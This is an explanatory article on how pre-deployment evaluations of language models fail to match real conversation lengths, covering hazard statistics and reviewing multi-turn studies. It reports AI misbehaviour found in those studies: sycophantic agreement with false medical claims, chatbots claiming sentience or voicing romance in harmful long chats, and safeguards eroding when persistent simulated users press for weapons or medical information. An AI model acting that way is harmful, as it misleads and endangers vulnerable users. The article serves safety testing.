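# Matching pre-deployment evaluation to the real distribution of conversation lengths

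## Conversation length and what a test result means

A large language model, such as the ones used in ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text. In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer tests a new model before releasing it. Staff or software send the model prepared questions and requests, and a person or another program judges the replies. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Governments test models too. According to OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, 11 jurisdictions have followed the UK and the US in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and the American one has voluntary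 testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

A test result is often a rate, such as failure on 3 of 1,000 test items. That rate predicts how often the model will fail for users only if the test resembles real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that scores on benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. They cite models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Tests can also differ from real use in conversation length. Most test items end after one or a few exchanges, while some people talk to a released model for hundreds.

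A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, so it counts as two messages in studies that count single messages. A *conversation* is all the turns that share one context, which is the text the model works from when it writes a reply. Each time the user sends a message, the software normally passes the model the whole conversation so far. The model reads this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or shorten some of the text. The model's input at turn 150 is therefore very different from its input at turn 1, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

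A *prefix* is a conversation up to and including one user message. Testers use it to see how a model would reply at that point. A *grader* is the person or model that labels a reply, or a whole conversation, as a failure or not. Reliability engineers call the grading procedure an oracle. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) strictly separates failures from judgements about them, because a grader can miss real failures and mark acceptable replies as bad.

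### Why most test items are short

MT-Bench, a widely used conversational test from 2023, consists of 80 two-turn questions. The best models now score above 9 out of 10 on it, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026). A successor, MT-Bench-101, goes up to six turns. Even *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to measure the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance, stops at eight user turns, because longer conversations would have made it impossible to separate conversational skill from the ability to handle long texts.

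Part of the explanation, as Graf and colleagues point out, is that real multi-turn conversations are expensive to collect by hand and users are difficult to simulate. Multi-turn tests are also hard to build because what a user writes at turn 10 depends on what the model replied at turn 9. *One Battle After Another* (2025) describes three ways to handle this, each with a drawback. Testers can take a recorded conversation and have the new model answer only the last message, but then the model's own earlier replies never shape what follows. They can write a fixed series of user messages in advance, but this takes a lot of work and limits how deep the conversation can go. Or they can have a second language model play the user, but these conversations tend to wander and to carry the biases of the models involved.

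Some tests use longer conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* uses fixed Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, and *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests whether models keep following a user's changing constraints, uses 50 turns, a length that its designers chose and anyone can change. A test can include long conversations without matching the mix of lengths in real use.

Nor are turns the only measure of length. Consider three conversations:

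- A user exchanges 100 one-line messages with a model in an evening, for perhaps 5,000 tokens in all.
- A programmer sends one message asking for a repair to a large codebase. The model makes 150 tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file or search the web) and works through 300,000 tokens in two hours.
- A student comes back to the same chat ten times over three weeks.

The evening chat is the longest in turns, the programmer's request in tokens or tool calls, and the student's chat in elapsed time. Zhao lists the response, the conversation, the token and the hour as possible units for a failure rate, and insists that the unit fit the service. The turn is a sensible default for chat, because the user can push the model, and the model can fail, at each turn. It is a poor default for models that work alone for days, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*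 (2026) calls for evaluations to reflect the "horizon length" of real deployment.

### Exposure

Suppose that a model has the same small chance *p* of failing at every turn, whatever came before. The chance that it gets through one turn without failing is 1 − *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* turns is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is

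1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of failure on each turn stays at *p* = 1 in 10,000, about 200 of a million two-turn conversations (0.02%) would contain a failure. Among a million 200-turn conversations, about 19,800 (about 2%) would, roughly a hundred times as many.

This effect is *exposure*, the rise in the chance of at least one failure that comes only from having more turns, with the risk per turn unchanged. Explaining it requires no theory about how long conversations affect models. A two-turn test can therefore measure the risk per turn accurately and still badly mislead readers who take its score as the risk per conversation.

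### Drift and hazard

The risk per turn may of course change. *Drift* is a change in the model's behaviour, and so in the risk per turn, as a conversation goes on. To describe risk that varies, statisticians use the *hazard*: the chance that the first failure happens at a given turn, if none has happened before. (In the *International AI Safety Report* the same word means any event or activity that could cause harm.) If *h*₁ is the hazard at turn 1, *h*₂ at turn 2 and so on, the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns becomes

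1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

and the simpler formula is the special case in which every *h* equals *p*. The four invented cases below all start from a hazard of 1 in 10,000.

| Risk per turn | Failure within 2 turns | Within 20 turns | Within 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| Ten times higher after turn 20 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 16.6% |
| Ten times lower after turn 20 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.38% |
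| 1 in 100 in one conversation out of a hundred, zero in the rest | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.87% |

A two-turn test cannot distinguish between these models. If the hazard rises, the short test understates the risk in long conversations by more than the extra exposure alone would explain, and the simple formula gives 2% when the true figure is nearly 17%. If the hazard falls, the gap between the short test and the long conversation shrinks, and the formula's estimate is too high.

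In the last row, the hazard within each conversation stays constant. But the risky conversations fail early and leave the pool of those without a failure, so the hazard across the pool drops from 1 in 10,000 at the first turn to roughly 1 in 73,000 at turn 200. Someone who saw only the pooled curve might wrongly conclude that the model grows safer with length. A changing hazard therefore doesn't prove drift, because the mixture of users can also produce it.

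Measured hazards do vary over a conversation. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward and end the run, which counted as failure, or wait for a larger reward at the end. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, 17.6% ended in failure, and 6.2% failed at the first step, after which the risk was low. The pattern differed a good deal between models, though. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run, which a test of a few steps would have missed. The task is artificial and the models are no longer current, so only the shapes of the hazard curves matter here. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of models under adversarial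 questioning, also found that the risk of failure was not constant over a conversation.

Whether a model's accuracy rises or falls as a conversation gets longer depends on the model and on what the earlier turns contain. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions, either at the start of a conversation or at the end of one lasting 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. Phi-4-mini became more accurate with length whatever the earlier turns contained. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with length when the earlier turns had pushed towards the wrong answer, and it also answered "I don't know" less often as the conversation grew.

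### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The post was about users in acute mental distress and referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during a crisis. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that the post followed news of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT.

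OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. OpenAI gives the example of a user who talks about suicide. ChatGPT may rightly refer the person to a crisis line at first, yet much later in a long exchange give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

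That is a claim of drift from the people with the best access to the data. But the post contains no failure rate and no number of turns at which the trouble begins. Its example alone would fit exposure just as well, because a model with a small constant risk per turn will also sometimes answer well at first and badly much later. To separate the two, testers have to compare the risk per turn early and late in conversations, on requests that are otherwise alike.

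OpenAI's later figures are more specific but measure something different. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a new set of long test conversations, modelled on real situations and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. It cautions that error rates on its deliberately hard evaluations do not represent average traffic, so the 95% can't be used to predict reliability for ordinary users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also says there that risk can build up across separate conversations, which tests of single conversations will not catch, however long they are.

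### The operational profile

Software engineers addressed a version of this problem decades ago with the *operational profile*, a list of the ways a system is used and the probability of each in real use. Musa, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, argued in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) that testers should divide their effort in proportion to use, so that if the schedule cuts testing short, the most-used operations have had the most testing. The profile also lets testers combine separate results into one forecast by multiplying the failure rate in each class of use by that class's share of use and adding the products. Zhao argues that reliability claims about language models need the same foundation, and separates testing that hunts for faults, which rightly favours hard cases, from testing that estimates how often users will meet a failure. Researchers have only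 partly applied the idea to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) worked out the statistics but, for lack of real usage data, constructed its profiles from benchmark datasets. An operational profile for conversations needs to start from usage records.

Matching the test to real conversation lengths is worth the effort because even a tiny stratum (one class of conversations in the profile) can largely determine the overall failure rate. Suppose, in an invented profile, that 90% of conversations last 2 turns, 9% last 20 and 1% last 200, with a constant failure risk of 1 in 10,000 per turn. The overall failure rate is then 0.056% of conversations, nearly three times what a two-turn test would show, and the longest 1% of conversations account for just over a third of the failures. If the risk rises tenfold after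 turn 20, the overall rate is 0.20%, and that same 1% accounts for about four-fifths of the failures.

An evaluation has to match the real distribution of conversation length, persistence and hostile intent. *Persistence* is how long a user keeps pursuing a request or theme after the model refuses, redirects or disagrees. There is no reason to expect the same risk from two hundred turns of help with a novel as from two hundred turns of pressing for the same refused answer. *Hostile intent* is a user's aim to obtain output that the model should not give. As the last row of the table shows, when the risk is concentrated in one conversation out of a hundred, forecasting it requires knowing that share and how long those conversations run. The evaluation also has to match how the three quantities occur together. If the users who mean harm are also the ones who persist, a test in which hostile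 users all give up after two turns will greatly underestimate the risk, even if its average length and share of hostile users are right.

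## Testing whether behaviour changes as ordinary conversations grow longer

Testers have three main ways to look for drift when nobody is attacking the model. They can ask the same question at different points in a conversation, give the same task either all at once or in pieces, or compare long and short conversations from real logs.

The first two methods are experiments in which the tester decides how long each conversation lasts. A difference in the results therefore comes from something the tester changed, although that may not be length alone. In logs, users decide when to stop, so a difference between long and short conversations may come from differences between the users.

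### The same question at different depths

Neergaard and colleagues used this design to test Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. They wrote four kinds of script, which they call scaffolds, for the turns before each question. In the first, the user asked the model to confirm how it would answer. In the second, the user asked about subjects related to the question. The third replaced those subjects with made-up names, and the fourth also nudged the model towards the wrong answer.

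As the conversation grew, the ratio of right to wrong answers rose in eight of the twelve combinations of three models and four scaffolds, showed no significant change in three, and fell in one. That one was Qwen2.5 with the misleading scaffold, where the ratio fell by about 1.5% per turn, or roughly a quarter over 20 turns. With no preceding conversation, Qwen2.5 had given nearly four right answers for every wrong one. The fall is modest, but the model also said "I don't know" less often, so users would have had less warning that an answer might be wrong.

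However, the scaffolds change more than length. The researchers meant the first one to test length alone, but its turns include instructions not to guess and to rely on accepted facts, which could improve the answers by themselves. The misleading scaffold repeats its nudge every five turns, so a 21-turn conversation contains four nudges and a 6-turn conversation contains one. Any apparent effect of length may therefore come from the number of nudges. DeepSeek also got only 14% of the questions right when asked without a preceding conversation, so it had a lot of room to improve.

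A better control adds turns that contain nothing relevant. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real coding sessions donated by 29 people and ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so that no question could affect a later measurement. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same character count and turn structure. Because the lengths are equal, any difference between the two results must come from the content of the real session.

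The main comparison used 23 models and one session of 1,242 turns, copied at 12 positions. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of a trained assistant. For example, a model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat might, after hours of debugging, answer "Python" when asked for its favourite programming language. For 17 of the 23 models, scores were at least 0.30 lower with the real session than with the filler. The gap was smaller for the other six, and at least one of them scored slightly higher with the real session.

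The gap was often present at the earliest position and stayed about the same at later ones. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced similar gaps, which suggests that the gap comes from the kind of material in the context rather than from one particular history. But the prefixes were only about 30,000 characters long, far less text than such a session produces. The later positions therefore probably differ in which part of the session the model saw rather than how much of it, so the stable gap is weak evidence about very long contexts.

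A wordier model is not necessarily a worse one. Ding and colleagues found that the same prefixes made some models break a simple formatting rule and write longer replies in plain chat, but made their tool calls more accurate when the models continued the original coding task.

### The same task at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. One task is a school maths problem about a boy making snowballs. In the single-turn version, the model gets the whole problem in one message. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks only how long the boy will need, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

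The researchers ran every task ten times in each condition with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task arrived in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

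They ran each task ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, which is roughly its score on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model scores between 85 and 95 when it gets a task whole, and between 30 and 90 when it gets the task in pieces. Its good runs are almost as good as before, but a user can no longer count on getting one. In the actual tests, giving tasks in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Turning the models' randomness setting down to zero didn't fix the unreliability.

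According to Laban and Hayashi, the models answer too early, guess the missing details and then hold on to those guesses. The problem is missing information, and their follow-up suggests that the number of turns matters little. They split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable with only two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. A two-turn test would have caught this failure, provided that the first turn left something out. Neergaard and colleagues similarly object that conversations of about six turns cannot establish whether length itself does harm.

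Newer models still do worse when a task is given in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, and found that the size of the loss depended heavily on both the task and the model. The models that did best on whole tasks were not always the ones that held up best when tasks were split.

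They then tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its scores. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its last reply. Scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this also shortened the conversations, they reran the test on a smaller sample, repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In that sample, scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. So any harm came from the content of the earlier replies, not their length.

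Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse when given the task in pieces. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. This figure overstates the benefit of editing, because each conversation got about six attempts and a model that tries again will sometimes succeed. A control with unedited replays confirmed that editing helped more than retrying alone, but only on a set of Qwen3-14B conversations.

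Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, rather than to a loss of ability. That fits the small fall in aptitude. Training can also remove most of the gap, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used it to restore models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Testers therefore can't assume that a new model has the same gap as its predecessor.

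### Forgotten instructions

Instructions are convenient to test over many turns because a grader can check the same instruction at every turn. *SEQUOR* contains 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which users ask everyday questions and give lasting instructions such as a word limit. The user messages are fixed in advance, so the user never grows impatient or changes the subject in response to a bad reply. *SEQUOR* tests ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

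Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth when the user gave one instruction at the start. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions together, and by 63% when the user added them over time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models, lost no more than 12% with a single instruction, but 40% when instructions accumulated.

In some conversations, the user replaced the old instruction every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at each replacement, even 40 turns in. The models could therefore still follow a fresh instruction late in a long conversation, and the fall in accuracy depended on how many turns had passed since the user gave the instruction. After a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first instruction, so the earlier conversation did have some effect, perhaps because old instructions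 interfered with new ones.

Truncation is another possible cause. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could have included the instruction. Testers can ask the model to repeat the instruction to find out whether it was dropped or just not followed. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures recall and compliance separately, because a model may recall an instruction without following it.

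### Persona drift and sycophancy

*Persona drift* is a model's gradual move away from the helpful assistant character its developers trained it to have. The early evidence is thin. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself. One explanation, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as a hypothesis, is that the developer's opening instructions influence the model less as more text follows them.

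*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a more direct measurement. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that separates assistant-like replies from other characters. Three stronger models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models' activity shifted only slightly along this direction in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

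Conversation length explained the models' behaviour poorly. The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but it barely predicted the change from the previous reply. The models seemed to respond mainly to what the user had just written. If real users tend to become more personal over 50 turns, the replies will change with them, and a plot of behaviour by turn number will look like drift even if the same message at turn 1 would have produced the same reply.

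The shift may still matter for safety. In a separate two-turn experiment, the model gave harmful answers on the second turn more often the further the first turn had moved it from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation (0.39–0.52).

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is also more common in conversations than in single messages. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to a user's false medical claim in about 2–3% of single-turn trials and 6–9% of multi-turn trials. Invented evidence from the user raised the rate in single-turn trials but lowered it in multi-turn ones, so the single-turn results were also misleading about which users are most likely to get a sycophantic answer. In longer tests such as *SPINE* (2026), which has up to 25 turns, the user pushes throughout, so the results reflect resistance to pressure more than the effect of length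 in ordinary conversations.

### Results that level off, or show no drift

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift settles at a stable level, which they call a context equilibrium. They measured how far the word-by-word probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B differed from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn. Over eight to ten turns, the difference fluctuated but did not grow steadily. Reminding the models of the goal reduced it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

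To estimate that level, the researchers plotted each turn's change against the current difference and found that high values tended to fall. Random noise produces the same pattern, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one, even when the underlying level is slowly climbing. Results from ten turns are also weak evidence about conversations of a hundred turns. And a difference from GPT-4.1 is not in itself a failure, since two models can give correct answers in different words. The study is good evidence only against runaway drift in short conversations.

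Other results show a similar pattern. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real threads of patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, then stayed roughly level. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores also levelled off, while Llama's kept falling. But the follow-up questions may have been harder than the first ones. All 238 threads had at least three questions, but only 40 had a sixth, so the later averages are also based on a different group of patients.

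*PASK* (2026) followed interactions for up to 60 turns. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 by turns 9–12, then declined. GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from 63.1 to 60.7. If testing had stopped at turn 12, Gemini 3 Flash would have appeared to improve as conversations grew longer.

Tests of spoken conversation have found no steady decline in performance. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and the score. Its conversations were short, and people had checked the earlier replies and removed any errors, so a model had no mistakes to build on. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether extra turns do harm by themselves, but it is poorly suited to testing what happens after a model makes a mistake. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), most speech systems performed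 worse at the second turn and recovered at the third.

### Logs of conversations that went wrong

Few experiments come close to the length or intensity of the conversations that worry people most. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the records identified the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the longest had 5,067, or roughly 2,500 turns.

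The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used Gemini 3 Flash to label the logs. They then used a regression to estimate how many more messages followed each kind, controlling for the message's position in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Chatbot claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations.

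Moore and colleagues raise the possibility that safeguards wear out, but they say their results are correlations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for thousands of messages may have more time to reach romance. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. The number of messages remaining is the total length multiplied by the share still to come, so when position is held fixed, it depends mostly on total length. The finding therefore shows only that romantic messages tend to appear in longer conversations.

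Moore and colleagues chose these people because they had come to harm, and collected no comparable logs from people who talked for just as long and were fine. The logs therefore can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, or how much a long conversation raises the risk. One participant also supplied 31% of all the messages. The automatic labels varied in reliability, and agreement with human labels was barely better than chance for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, one of the behaviours linked to longer conversations. The logs are still a detailed record of what testers should look for, and proof that harmful conversations can run far beyond the 50 turns of the longest experiments on instructions.

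### Estimating the hazard by turn

With logs from a broader group of users, a tester can estimate the hazard at each turn. This is difficult because most conversations end before anything goes wrong, and they end at different points. If a conversation ends after three turns without a failure, the tester knows that the model got through those turns, but not whether it would have failed on the fourth. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Counting it as a success at every later turn would make the model look safer than it is, and discarding it would lose the evidence from the first three turns.

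The *Kaplan–Meier curve*, named after the two researchers who published the method in 1958, uses each conversation for as long as it lasts. At every turn, the tester divides the number of first failures by the number of conversations that reached that turn without one. The result is the estimated hazard. If *d* is the number of first failures at a turn and *n* the number of conversations still at risk, the chance of getting through *t* turns without a failure is again a product:

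(1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) … (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here is the calculation for 100 invented conversations.

| Turn | Still at risk | First failures | Hazard | Chance of no failure so far | Ended after this turn without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2/100 = 2% | 0.98 | 48 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 1/50 = 2% | 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960 | 24 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 1/25 = 4% | 0.960 × 0.96 = 0.922 | 14 |
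| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 0.922 × 0.90 = 0.830 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0/5 = 0% | 0.830 × 1 = 0.830 | 5 |

At the lengths people actually chose, five of the 100 conversations (5%) contained a failure. The estimate from the curve is higher, at 17%, because it is the chance of a failure within five turns if everybody stayed that long.

The last rows are based on very few conversations. With one failure in ten conversations, a standard 95% interval for the true hazard runs from 0.3% to 45%. Even if the hazard at turn 5 were 30%, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the five conversations failed at that turn. A published curve should therefore give the number of conversations still at risk at each turn, and readers should distrust its right-hand end.

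Testers also have to define failure before they can count it. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a conversation fails at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and conversations that last ten turns without failing count as censored. The researchers repeated the analysis with other thresholds to check that their conclusion held. When fewer than half of the conversations fail before the test ends, the median time to failure is unknown, so *Time-To-Inconsistency* reports some medians as "7.8+" rounds.

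### People who stay are different

A Kaplan–Meier curve assumes that people who leave at a given turn would have faced the same risk afterwards as those who stay. This assumption is often doubtful for chatbots, because someone who wants a recipe leaves after two turns, while someone who is lonely, or convinced of having made a great discovery, may stay for 200.

Suppose 90% of users leave after two turns and face a risk of 1 in 10,000 per turn. The other 10% stay for 100 turns, and because of what they talk about, their risk is 10 in 10,000 from the first turn. The pooled hazard is 1.9 in 10,000 at turn 1. At turn 3, when only the second group is left, it is 10 in 10,000, a fivefold rise even though no user's risk changed.

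One check is to look at the early turns of conversations that later became long. In this example, those conversations would already show the higher risk at turn 1, which suggests that it comes from the users and not from drift. This check can mislead if failures make people leave, because short conversations will then contain a disproportionate number of failures. Another check is to compare early and late turns within the same long conversations. This keeps the user constant but not the subject, and the results on persona drift suggest that the subject can matter more than the turn number.

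A regression can allow for some of these differences. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the marshmallow-test study, used the form

log[*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))] = α(*t*) + β*x*

where *h*(*t*) is the hazard at step *t*, α(*t*) gives each step its own starting level, and *x* describes the conditions of the run, with β measuring their effect. In a study of chat logs, *x* could include the subject of the first message or the user's age group. It can only include what somebody recorded, though, and a log rarely shows why a person kept talking.

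The marshmallow-test study didn't have this problem, because every run that had not failed stopped at step 20 and no user decided when to leave. Testers can also avoid it by randomly assigning conversations to different lengths and ending each with the same request. If failures still become more common in longer conversations, and matched filler does not produce the same rise, the content of those conversations is the likely cause. If the rise appears only in the logs, testers should first check which users stayed for the longer conversations.

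## Testing how models respond to users who persist

A user can persist in a short conversation, for example by asking for the same refused answer four times in a row. To test persistence separately from conversation length, testers keep the user's aim the same, vary how long the user pursues it, and have a grader label every reply. Scoring only the last reply would hide when the model gave way and whether it recovered. Only usage records can show how long real users persist.

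### Persistence as a test variable

When a test adds turns, other things can easily change too. *MedPRESS* (2026) uses five-turn conversations in which a patient presses a model to agree with something medically unsafe, with a different kind of pressure each time. The models agreed in 5.9% of first replies and in 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience. Agreement fell to 39.0% when the patient appealed to what other people do, mostly because the replies became noncommittal. It was 75.7% in the final turn, after a direct challenge. We can't tell from these figures whether the models had grown firmer by the third turn or had met a weaker argument.

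*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, separates the two better. Nine models each gave a verdict, for example on whether a text was toxic, and then faced ten turns of pushback. When the user kept repeating one mild objection, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts, with little change after the second turn. When another model tailored each new challenge to the conversation so far, they kept about 80% after one turn but about 50% after ten. The items were the same, so the difference came from how the user pushed back. A test that only repeats a request may therefore miss most of the failures an adaptive user would find. The researchers chose borderline items, which led models to change more verdicts under simple repetition. On the one dataset where they checked, this choice made almost no difference to the adaptive results.

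A persistent user also gives the model more chances to fail. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times, with no special attack. By the author's informal reading, about 42% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

A test of persistence therefore needs a control in which a user makes the same request in a series of fresh conversations, one for each turn the persistent user takes. Suppose that a model gives in to 2% of fresh requests. Over 50 separate attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If 64% of 50-turn conversations also contain a failure, persistence helped only by giving the user more attempts. Only a higher figure would suggest that the pressure itself makes the model more likely to give in. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises testers to fix the number of attempts beforehand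 and to report failures both per attempt and in total, so that they can't stop when the results look favorable.

### A steep decline in three open-weight models

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) told a simulated user to keep pursuing a single harmful request for much longer than most tests do. The user sought either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. The tested models were the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, and a second copy of each model played the user. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled every reply.

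Salmani and Lewis measured depth in messages from both sides, counting the opening request as zero. Depth 11 is therefore the model's 6th reply, and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they had each side write two alternatives at every step and scored every branch of the tree, repeating this with ten random seeds. Branches multiply too fast to do this at greater depths, so they sampled 2,500 conversations to depth 101 for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

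| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A six-turn test would have revealed most of the decline but would still have made the models look considerably safer than they were at turn 51.

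Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the falling shares don't directly give the hazard, which is the risk at each turn that a conversation still safe until then will fail. A conversation that went wrong at turn 3 and never recovered still counts as unsafe at turn 51. If no conversations recovered, GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 100% to 55% over five turns on the weapons request implies a hazard of about 11% per turn, while the fall from 55% to 38% over the next 45 turns implies only 0.8%. In that case, the risk of a first failure was concentrated in the opening turns, even though the curve kept falling to the end. If some conversations did recover, the hazard can't be calculated from the shares alone. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations also examine recovery and the time to the first unsafe reply.

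They also caution that their study doesn't show length alone to be the cause, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together. Increasingly explicit requests can't explain the late decline, since the model's replies kept getting worse after about turn 15 to 20, even though Llama Guard labelled around half or more of the simulated user's messages safe from then on. But a message that looks harmless can still pursue a harmful aim, such as "go on" after a partial answer about weapons.

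All of these results depend on one classifier. Another classifier or a person might label partial answers and vague refusals differently, and a harmful conversation history might lead a classifier to mark a harmless late reply as unsafe. The three models are also small, with 3 to 26 billion parameters. Although 2,500 conversations give a precise estimate for one request, two requests are a poor guide to the others a persistent user might make.

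### Frontier models that failed early or not at all

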